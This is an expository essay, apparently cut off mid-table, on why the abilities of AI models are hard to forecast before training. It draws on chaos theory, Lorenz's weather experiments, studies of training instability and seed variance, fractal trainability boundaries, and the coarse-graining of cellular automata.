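# Predicting what a complex system will do from approximate knowledge of its conditions, and the limits of forecasting AI capabilities

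## What is known before training and what a forecaster wants to know

Forecasting AI capabilities means predicting what an AI model will be able to do before anyone has trained it. Most of this work concerns large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers have to commit the money for training before they see the result, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. When developers commit this money, they know the training conditions only approximately. These conditions are everything that determines a training run: the data and their order, the design of the network, the settings, the amount of computation and the source of its random choices.

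The same difficulty arose earlier in other sciences. Complexity science studies systems of many interacting parts, whose joint behaviour is hard to infer from the parts themselves. Examples of these complex systems include the weather, an economy, and a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts real text better.

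The measure of error is the loss. If the text continues with the token x_t, and the network gave that token the probability p, the error at that point is −ln p. The loss is the average over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(x_t | all earlier tokens)

A network that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 possible tokens has a loss of ln 100,000, about 11.5. One that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.4. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions.

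*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run at the Allen Institute for AI in unusual detail. The institute released the data and code for two models, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Anyone can test a checkpoint or resume training from it. The larger model has 32 billion weights. Its first stage of training, called pre-training, used 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, which makes well over half a million updates, and took about 45 days on as many as 1,024 specialised chips. A random seed is a single number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

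Pre-training yields a base model that continues text. Developers then train it further on selected examples (fine-tuning) and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt, and the update makes well-graded answers more likely. These later stages can greatly affect performance. Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-weight model trained to reason step by step, scored 80.6 per cent on the 2024 problems of a hard American mathematics competition, while its predecessor OLMo 2 Instruct, with the same number of weights, scored 4.6 per cent. A forecaster who knew only the size of the network would have had no reason to expect the scores to differ.

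### What a developer knows before the run

Some of the conditions are known exactly before training, since the network's design, the update rule and the seed are all specified in code. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that because mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, the limits of prediction come less from a mismatch between theory and reality than from the difficulty of understanding the system. Knowing a condition exactly may not help a forecaster much. For example, nobody can tell from the seeds alone whether a run with seed 42 will turn out better than one with seed 43.

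A developer knows other conditions only roughly. The Olmo team knew which sources went into its 5.9-trillion-token mix (web pages, academic papers, code and more), but no one can read that much text, so no one can list what there is to learn from it. The team also changed the length of training, stretching the second half of the smaller model's schedule to reach the end of the data and stopping the larger model's run early, at 5.5 trillion tokens. Crashes also caused delays. Ettinger and colleagues write that theory is too undeveloped to supply the right settings for reinforcement learning, so they tried several and kept what worked. After the first release, they continued their best run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. Anyone forecasting the result on the first day would have had to predict the developers' later decisions as well as the network's behaviour.

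Before training, the developer does not know the final weights or what the model will be able to do. Small trial models are of limited help. The Olmo team's largest experiments of this sort used a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, and models trained with so little computation can score no better than guessing on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Outsiders know even less, because most leading developers publish little about how they build their models.

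### Laplace's claim and the question he left open

In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic account of what complete knowledge would bring. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could analyze it all. For such an intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace did not expect people to reach that state. He held that probability depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge.

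A training run comes close to meeting Laplace's condition of knowing the starting state and the laws, since the starting weights, the data and the update rule are all stored on disk. But the obvious way to get from them to the final weights is to carry out the updates, which is to train the model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes from this that predicting a model's abilities beforehand is very difficult and probably impossible. The paper compares networks with cellular automata, grids of cells that change by a simple rule, and draws on the philosopher Mark Bedau's idea that even Laplace's supercalculator would have to simulate such a system step by step to learn its later state. This conclusion is plausible, though unproven, if it is about deriving every ability from the code, but it would be too strong a claim about forecasting in general, because developers do predict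 the loss before training. Forecasters don't need the value of each weight if they can predict a few quantities accurately enough.

The practical question is whether approximate knowledge gives approximate predictions. Laplace's favourite example suggests that it does. Working from imperfect measurements, the astronomer Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would alter the orbit of Halley's comet, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed the prediction.

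In *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, a paper he delivered in Cambridge in 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system stable when an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small change in its future state, and unstable when such a change can make a finite difference in a finite time. Where conditions are unstable, approximate knowledge of the present makes prediction impossible, even though strict laws govern every step. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and the spark that sets fire to a forest. Chaos theory later quantified how fast small differences grow in unstable systems. But Maxwell also held that these points of instability are isolated, and that one can often use statistics to predict how people behave in crowds. Whether approximate knowledge is enough therefore depends on the system and on which of its features one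 wants to predict.

### Two meanings of "emergence"

The word "emergence" turns up everywhere in this subject, in two senses that have almost opposite consequences for a forecaster.

In complexity science, an emergent property is a property of the whole that a few new variables describe and predict without tracking the parts. It need not appear suddenly. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of a fluid, which engineers describe by its mass and pressure rather than molecule by molecule.

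Writers on language models usually mean something else by "emergent". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the short form of this definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's claims depend on both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether the jumps in ability are as sudden as they look.

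Both usages draw on Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which may be why people confuse them. An emergent property helps prediction because it allows a short description that works, whereas an ability is called emergent only if extrapolation from smaller models failed to predict it. A better method might have predicted the same ability in advance.

CSET adds that, in a looser sense, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm, then find out what the model can do after training it.

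### The puzzle as researchers put it in 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written at the AI company Anthropic, gave the first clear statement of the forecasting problem for language models, which it described as a paradox. A large model's loss on a broad body of text falls predictably as developers add weights, data and computation, but developers cannot predict the model's specific abilities, the inputs people will give it or the outputs it will produce.

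Ganguli and colleagues' best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's model family of 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. They argued that the two findings are compatible because any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. They compared this to weather forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

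Users' inputs can also bring out abilities that a model's developers did not plan to offer. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right prompts they could get it to discuss any topic. The game still had the full range of the underlying model's abilities. Ganguli and colleagues argue that predictable loss makes large models a safer investment, so companies build them even though nobody can say in advance what the models will do once they are in use.

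The evidence for abruptness was thin. GPT-3 came in no size between 13 and 175 billion weights, so the addition figures cannot show whether accuracy jumped or rose gradually. The paper also dates from a time when a larger pre-training run was the main way to improve a model. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a forecaster has more conditions to track.

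*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, still describes overall loss as predictable before training, but reports that the same kind of extrapolation fails for individual capabilities. It reports that researchers have responded by trying to forecast particular behaviours directly.

### Four forecasting questions

"Can we predict what the model will do?" runs together questions that call for different evidence:

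1. What value will an aggregate take, such as the loss on a large body of unseen text?
2. What will the model score on a named task, such as a particular set of mathematics problems?
3. If a developer trains the same design on the same data with different seeds, what share of the runs will learn a given ability?
4. Which behaviours will appear that nobody has put on a list?

Success with one kind of forecast carries over poorly to the others. A correct forecast of the loss does not determine the score on three-digit addition, as GPT-3 showed. A score forecast may hold for the typical run but fail for the developer's own run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work in which capabilities mostly arose at similar stages across runs, but some runs differed substantially. A forecast for a single run may therefore have to be a probability.

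The paradox that Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022 did not isolate this question about odds. They called outputs unpredictable because one finished model can give many different responses to the same prompt. Whether a second training run with the same recipe would produce a model with the same abilities is a separate question.

Unlisted behaviours are the hardest to forecast, because a score forecast needs a test, and people can only design tests for behaviours they have thought of. CSET says that we cannot predict capabilities that we did not think to measure. A forecaster might still estimate how many unlisted behaviours will appear, or in what area, without being able to name one.

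### When an outcome counts as a surprise

A capability surprise is an ability that appears much earlier or later than a stated forecast made likely, or that no forecast had named. This definition uses stated forecasts so that it can be checked, because observers often call a new ability surprising when they had not been paying attention. Applying it requires a document from before the result that gives the task, the score that counts as success, the assumed training conditions and a probability.

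Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent probability that a planned model will solve between 40 and 60 per cent of the problems in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which models are scored. A result of 57 per cent would fit the forecast, while 85 per cent would be a surprise. A result of 62 per cent would also fall outside the range, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one time in ten with 90 per cent ranges, so one near miss is only weak evidence of poor calibration.

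Loosely worded expectations cannot be scored this way. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers named the network's design and training objective as possible reasons and suggested training a model of comparable size with a different design. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no such change of design, later beat chance on the same test. GPT-3's developers had attached no probability to their explanation and named no model size at which it would fail, so PaLM's result, though it looks surprising, cannot be compared with a forecast.

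The document also has to specify how people may use the model. CSET notes that asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. If someone discovers such a technique a year after release, the model's measured ability changes even though its weights have not. A forecast that names the permitted prompts and tools can be marked right or wrong on the day of release. If it leaves them open, a prompt discovered later could change whether the forecast counts as correct.

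The check for unlisted behaviours is cruder. Someone compares what the trained model does with the list written beforehand and judges whether each new behaviour falls under an existing heading. If all the headings are as broad as "writes computer code", hardly any behaviour will count as unlisted.

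## How fast small unknowns grow

A forecast made from approximate knowledge starts with an error, and the first thing to find out is whether that error grows and how quickly. Meteorologists worked out how to calculate this decades before large language models existed, so their method is the natural one to try on neural networks.

### A rounding error in a weather model

In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to re-examine part of a computer simulation of the weather. To save time he restarted it from the middle, typing in numbers from an earlier printout. The computer had used the value 0.506127, but the printout showed only 0.506. After about an hour the machine had simulated two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones. Lorenz suspected a faulty vacuum tube until he compared the two runs and saw that they agreed at first and then drifted apart,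 with the difference doubling about every four simulated days.

The rounding error of 0.000127 is about one part in 4,000 of the original value. An error that doubles every four days doubles twelve times in 48 days, growing by a factor of 4,096. This is consistent with Lorenz's recollection that all resemblance between the runs disappeared somewhere in the second month.

The model contained no randomness, so the same inputs always produced the same weather. But it was unstable in Maxwell's sense, and Lorenz had now seen how quickly the instability took effect. In 1963, "Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow" showed the same sensitivity in a system of only three equations, a greatly simplified model of how a fluid moves when heated from below.

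### From growth rate to forecast horizon

Suppose two runs of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. In a chaotic system the distance between them grows exponentially, at least while it remains small:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby runs separate. If λ is negative, errors shrink and approximate knowledge is good enough. Strictly, a system has a set of exponents, because the rate depends on the direction of the initial displacement. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) explains that forecasters usually need only the largest because a typical displacement has some component in the fastest-growing direction, and that component eventually dominates.

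Now let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and T the time at which the error reaches it. Then Δ ≈ δ₀ e^(λT). Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If Δ is as large as the difference between two unrelated states of the system, T is the forecast horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the same formula in steps instead of time. The paper applies it to a signal passing through a network's layers, to training, and to text generation, though it notes that nobody has yet measured the exponent for text generation.

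Forecast length grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so long forecasts require very large gains in accuracy. For Lorenz's three equations at their usual settings, λ is about 0.906 per unit of time. Each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting state therefore extends the forecast by only ln(1,000)/0.906, or about 7.6 time units.

The formula is approximate because λ is a long-run average, and growth over any particular stretch can be faster or slower. For two runs of the Lorenz equations that start 0.00001 apart, with a tolerance of 40 (roughly the full height of the system's swings), the formula gives a horizon of about 17 time units. In a widely reproduced illustration, two runs with this starting difference stay together until about 23 time units.

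### When better measurement stops helping

In the three-equation system, a forecaster can always predict further ahead by measuring more accurately. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere. Air moves on many scales at once, from brief gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres wide. Errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones, because small eddies change faster, and the errors then spread to larger eddies.

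A short calculation shows why this could set a fixed limit. Let τ be the time an error takes to spread from eddies half the size of a weather system to the weather system itself. Suppose that each step down in size takes only a fraction r of the time of the step above it. An error that begins n steps down then reaches the top after

T = τ(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1))

However large n becomes, this sum never exceeds τ/(1 − r), so the forecast has a time limit unless the initial error is exactly zero. With made-up values of five days for τ and 0.6 for r, the limit is 12.5 days. A forecaster who already measures eddies ten halvings down would gain less than two hours from perfect knowledge of everything smaller.

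Researchers still dispute whether the real atmosphere works this way, and they also dispute the series behind such estimates. The usual figure of about two weeks goes back to models of the 1960s in which errors doubled every five days. The mathematician David Orrell argues that most of the error in weather forecasts comes from faults in the models, and that sensitivity to the starting state contributes fairly little. When a forecast of AI capabilities misses, the cause may likewise be the forecaster's formula rather than sensitivity to small unknowns.

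### What a forecaster can still predict

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson use chaos to respond to Laplace, with an argument much like Maxwell's about unstable systems. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days because historical averages for the same place are more accurate by then. No one can remove all of the uncertainty, since every instrument has finite precision and no system is completely isolated from outside forces.

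But those historical averages are a successful forecast, which is why Ganguli and colleagues could contrast a season's weather with a single day's. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of fairly simple chaotic systems remain predictable after the details no longer are, and that we can also produce realistic examples of how such a system behaves.

Meteorologists use ensemble forecasts as a middle ground between the detailed forecast and the long-run average. They run a model many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the measurements. If it rains in 35 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 70 per cent. The runs diverge over time, so the ensemble also indicates how long a detailed forecast is reliable.

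Heninger and Johnson describe two ways that statistical predictions can also fail. A system may have several stable regimes and settle into one or another depending on how it starts. If half of all runs settle near 10 and half near 30, the average of 20 describes none of them. The statistics themselves may also drift unpredictably, so old records are no longer a guide. They conclude that nobody can reliably predict the statistics in either case, although a few patterns may still hold, such as the way a turbulent fluid's energy divides among eddies of different sizes.

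This conclusion is a little too strong for systems with several regimes. A forecaster who knows the probability of each starting state can still use an ensemble to estimate the probability of each regime.

Unlike weather, which has a climate, training has no long-run average over time to use for forecasting, because a run goes once from random weights to a finished model and the developers change settings along the way. The useful statistics come from comparing many runs with different seeds. Nobody can afford that many runs of a leading model, so most of the evidence comes from small networks, many of them image classifiers.

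### What happens to a small change during training

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, deliberately ran an experiment similar to Lorenz's accident. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They then trained it again with every random choice the same, but changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

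After three passes through the data, one network classified 41.27 per cent of the test images correctly and the other 30.85 per cent. When training ended after 500 passes, the gap had almost closed, with scores of 90.12 and 90.0 per cent.

Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks that differed only by one-bit changes. On average, a pair disagreed about 10.6 per cent of the test images, almost as much as networks with entirely different random choices, which disagreed about 10.7 per cent. The standard deviation of accuracy, which measures how much accuracy varies between runs, was 0.21 percentage points after one-bit changes and 0.26 points when everything random varied. A small language model gave similar results. Only linear networks, which have no hidden layer between input and output, did not diverge. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

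A training run can turn out differently even when the developer fixes the seed. Some of the software that runs calculations on graphics chips gives very slightly different results each time, because exact repeatability would make it slower. Summers and Dinneen found that this variation alone produced a spread in accuracy of 0.22 points, compared with 0.23 for completely new starting weights. Developers can switch the variation off, but doing so reduces speed by about 15 per cent.

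In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested whether training stays this sensitive throughout. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the data in a different random order, with different random alterations to the images. They then mixed the weights of the two finished networks in varying proportions, such as 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other, and measured the error of each mixture. If every mixture works about as well as the originals, the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss. If the error rises for mixtures in between, a ridge separates them. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

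When they made the copies at the start, all but the smallest network were unstable, and the mixtures did no better than random guessing. Copies made later ended up in the same valley. This began 3 per cent of the way through training for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and 1.5 per cent for VGG-16, another classifier. Two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, took longer: 20 per cent for ResNet-50 and 16 per cent for Inception-v3. Because late copies have less time to drift apart, the researchers also gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run regardless of when they had made them, and the results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

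Changing the data order disturbs training at every step, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of a single small disturbance. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) disturbed one copy of a network once, then trained both copies on the same data in the same order. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to leave a high ridge in the loss between the finished networks. The same disturbance 0.5 per cent of the way through training had much less effect. By the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about a tenth the size of the original random weights, still separated the copies. A wider, shallower network and a gentler start to training reduced the early sensitivity but did not remove it.

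Together, these experiments suggest that image classifiers are very sensitive to small differences for a brief period at the start of training, then become increasingly stable. Summers and Dinneen found a result that doesn't fit this pattern easily. They kept their networks identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let the random choices differ, yet the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the choices differed from the start. The conflict may arise because the experiments measured different things. Networks in the same valley can still make different mistakes on individual images, so their accuracies can keep varying after the choice of valley is fixed.

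The pattern is less consistent for language models. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were usually far more stable than new ones. But extra pre-training made Google's BERT language model more sensitive to disturbances during fine-tuning on some tasks, and it did the same to OLMo, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, during fine-tuning on mathematics problems. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that long pre-training will make a base model's later training stable.

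The horizon formula also doesn't carry over to training, because it assumes exponential growth. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in both the distance between the weights and the height of the ridge, and found it in neither. They reasonably call early training "chaotic" because tiny changes have large effects, but nobody can take a value of λ from their experiments and calculate how many training steps remain predictable.

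### Small changes in the settings

So far the small unknowns have been in the starting weights and the data order. Developers also choose settings, above all the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. If it is too high, the updates overshoot and the loss grows without limit. The boundary between learning rates that work and those that fail may not be a clean line.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped this line for a tiny two-layer network with 272 weights. He gave each layer its own learning rate, tried a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of combinations, and coloured each point by whether training succeeded. He then zoomed in on the line, doubling the magnification about 50 times, and new detail kept appearing across scales that differed by a factor of more than ten billion. A shape with structure at every magnification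 is a fractal, and near a fractal line, a change in the tenth digit of a learning rate can decide whether training works. The line was fractal in all six versions of the experiment, including one that used small random batches of data.

*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) reports a similar border for a small language model with 95,973 weights, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare. The border's fractal dimension, which is 1 for a smooth line and 2 for a pattern that fills the plane, was between about 1.54 and 1.98. The higher values need some caution because random speckle would also score close to 2. The result also depends on the loss thresholds Torkamandi chose for calling a run successful.

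Such borders can also arise without a neural network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports them for simple loss functions with an added cosine ripple. The border became fractal once the ripple was rough enough to give the loss extra dips and bumps.

The learning rate is hardly an unknown, since a developer sets it in code and knows every digit, but a forecaster can still go wrong when reasoning from one setting to another. Near the border, two successful runs do not guarantee that a setting between them will also succeed. Away from the border the problem largely disappears, and Sohl-Dickstein notes that some stretches of the border are not fractal. He chose the regions to magnify by hand, so his pictures don't show how common the effect is.

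Developers can't just stay far from the edge of instability, because the best settings tend to lie close to it. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) recounts a related finding from its authors' earlier work that a network reached 90 per cent accuracy in the fewest passes through the data at learning rates where almost every starting point was sensitive to small changes. Such sensitivity goes with fast learning, so it is not a sign that training has gone wrong.

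Even when a training run doesn't fail, its final weights can be unpredictable. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) describes training a small network on CIFAR-10 images with large updates. The overall size of the final weights, and how sharply the loss curved around them, changed erratically with small changes in the learning rate. But a user can't tell from either measurement how many images the network will classify correctly.

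### Different weights, similar accuracy

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same thing. A network's internal units have no fixed order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Kwok and colleagues tested whether their diverging networks differed only in this way by rearranging the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible. The ridge between them remained, so the networks probably did compute different things. The 10.6 per cent disagreement that Summers and Dinneen measured also suggests that diverging networks compute different things.

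That still leaves open whether one network is better than another. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To test whether the high-scoring networks were better, he split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so their high scores had come almost entirely from which images happened to be in the first half.

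The reason is that the networks' errors were almost independent of one another. One test image came out right in 36.2 per cent of runs, and another in 60.7 per cent. If the two results had nothing to do with each other, both would come out right in 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97 per cent, of runs. The actual figure was 21.83 per cent. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. With independent errors, the variance of accuracy on n images is

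(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Each network makes different mistakes, as if by tossing thousands of weighted coins, but the total number of mistakes barely changes. He estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar images, accuracy would vary between runs by only 0.033 points.

In a separate test, Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and trained the network for 128 passes through the data. The altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14 per cent of test images, while networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19 per cent. The tiny change therefore made the networks differ almost as much as a new seed did, yet they were all almost equally accurate.

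The reassurance has limits, which show up in his estimates of how much accuracy would vary between runs if the supply of test cases were unlimited:

| What the runs learned, and how Jordan tested them | Standard deviation between runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 passes through the data | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 64 passes | 0.033 |
| ImageNet photographs, tested on similar photographs | 0.034 |
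| ImageNet photographs, tested on sketches | 0.257 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned on the same task | 2.08 |

Runs differed more when training was short, when the test material was unlike the training material, and most of all when a large language model's fine-tuning was unstable. The CIFAR-10 result is a poor guide to these cases, which matter for forecasting AI capabilities because developers of language models often care about tasks that the training text covers thinly, and they fine-tune nearly every model they release.

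Direct evidence from language models is mixed. The loss hardly varies between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five runs of a model with 300 million weights. Average scores over many tasks can also be steady. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, although three runs are too few to reveal a rare bad run.

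*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found much less agreement on individual benchmarks. Accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. It still varied substantially when the data order stayed fixed and only the starting weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, were relatively stable. Some of the variation on the other benchmarks could come from the particular choice of test questions, as in Jordan's experiment, but some could reflect real differences in what the models had learned.

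Weights diverge both between runs with almost identical accuracy and between runs that differ by several points, so this divergence does not by itself make a model's abilities unpredictable. To find out how predictable an ability is, a forecaster has to train with several seeds and measure how much that ability varies between runs, using enough test questions to separate real differences from luck.

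## Choosing a level of description at which prediction works

Nobody can predict a network's individual weights, so a forecaster has to choose quantities that do not depend on their exact values. Physicists do something similar when they coarse-grain a system, which means describing it with fewer variables and treating many detailed states as the same. For example, a weather report gives a single temperature for the air over a town instead of the speed of every molecule. The variables in some coarse descriptions can be predicted very well from their current values, but those in others can't, and it is often hard to tell beforehand which descriptions will work.

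### Why the basic laws do not supply the right variables

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, living or not, but denied that people who know these laws can work out from them how everything behaves. As more particles come together, new properties appear, and scientists need new concepts to describe them.

His simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes between the hydrogens to the other side about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. Phosphine, a similar molecule twice as heavy, turns inside out a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. The laws are the same for left and right in all three cases, but anyone describing sugar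 needs to know its handedness, a variable that does not appear in the laws.

Finding the right variables can take a long time. Anderson notes that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance, for 30 years before they managed it. A developer who knows the exact code of a training run is in a similar position. The update rule contains nothing about arithmetic or translation, so the developer can't tell from it which abilities to forecast. Anderson's argument rests on examples, though, and a 30-year delay shows only that such derivations are hard, not that they are impossible.

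### Why temperature and pressure are predictable

The pressure on the wall of a container comes from a huge number of molecular collisions. If N molecules contribute independently, the random variation in their total, as a share of the total, shrinks as 1/√N. With 100 molecules, the variation is about 10 per cent. A cubic centimetre of air holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, so the variation is about one part in five billion. The same averaging explains why Jordan's 60,000 image classifiers made almost the same number of mistakes even though they got different images wrong.

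In a solid or a liquid the particles influence one another, so their contributions are not independent. Averaging still works in equilibrium, for a reason that the mathematician Andrei Okounkov sets out in a short formula. Okounkov (2022), in *The Ising model in our dimension and our times*, writes E for the energy per unit of volume, T for the temperature, V for the volume, and S(E) for the logarithm of the number of arrangements with that energy, again per unit of volume. The probability of finding the energy E is then proportional to

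exp(−(V/T)(E − T·S(E)))

Because V multiplies the whole exponent, a small difference in free energy, E − T·S(E), makes a large difference in probability when the system is large. If one energy has a free energy 0.01T higher than another, the first is e^(−0.01V) times as likely as the second. That factor is 0.37 when V is 100 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when V is 10,000. A large body is therefore almost certain to have the energy with the lowest free energy, whatever its individual particles are doing. If two states tie for lowest, as a magnet's two directions do, averaging predicts the magnet's strength but not its direction.

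Many details of how particles interact also turn out not to matter. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains that many different systems show the same large-scale features, sometimes even the same numbers, which physicists call universality. For example, as a liquid and its vapour approach the temperature T_c at which they become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, with β about 0.33. The strength of a magnet that can point only up or down shrinks with the same β as it nears its own T_c, although the forces between its atoms are quite unlike those in a liquid. Physicists can therefore study a feature in the simplest system that has it, such as the Ising model, the standard simplified model of a magnet, which is a grid of sites that each point up or down and in which neighbours have lower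 energy when they agree.

Universality lets a forecaster be wrong about many microscopic details and still predict the large-scale behaviour correctly. But it does not fix every large-scale number, such as T_c, which differs between materials. Iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C and nickel at about 355 °C. A physicist may therefore know the shape of the curve from theory but still have to measure T_c.

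### Wolfram's claim that some processes have no shortcut

An astronomer with a formula for an idealised planet's orbit can calculate its position a million years from now as easily as its position tomorrow. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that most systems allow no such shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science*, he calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome without going through almost as many steps as the process itself.

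Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that a forecaster can work out what a system will do before it does it only by using more sophisticated computations than the system can carry out. But some very simple systems are universal computers, meaning that with the right starting state they can imitate any other computer. Since such a system can do any computation the forecaster's computer can, he concluded that no general method can predict its behavior faster than the system itself produces it.

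Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, of these elementary rules. Some produce stripes that are easy to extrapolate, while others produce patterns that look random.

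Mathematicians have proved that a few automata are universal, but Wolfram's claim that irreducibility is common in nature is a conjecture. He acknowledged in 1985 that the known ways of building universal computers out of physical systems were arcane. He later made the claim more strongly, writing that there can be "no easy theory for almost any behavior that seems to us complex". If that applied to every question about a training run, forecasting would be pointless.

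### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this pessimistic conclusion on Wolfram's own automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, pointed out in 2004 that it assumes the forecaster wants every detail, whereas physicists usually need only coarse or statistical information. They looked for coarse descriptions that follow simple rules of their own. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, give the full procedure:

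1. Group the cells into blocks of N. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, work out what the middle block will contain after N steps.
2. Choose a projection, which assigns a coarse value to each possible block and gives some different blocks the same value.
3. Check that the coarse rule is single-valued. Whenever two sets of three blocks have the same coarse values, their middle blocks must also have the same coarse value N steps later. A single exception means that this projection fails.

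If the check succeeds, the future coarse values depend only on the current ones. A forecaster can project the starting state onto the coarse values and run the coarse rule, and the result will exactly match a projection of the detailed system's state at the later time.

Rule 146, which produces a random-looking pattern, shows how this works. For each pattern of three cells, the table gives the next value of the middle cell under rule 146 and under the much simpler rule 128.

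| Present pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
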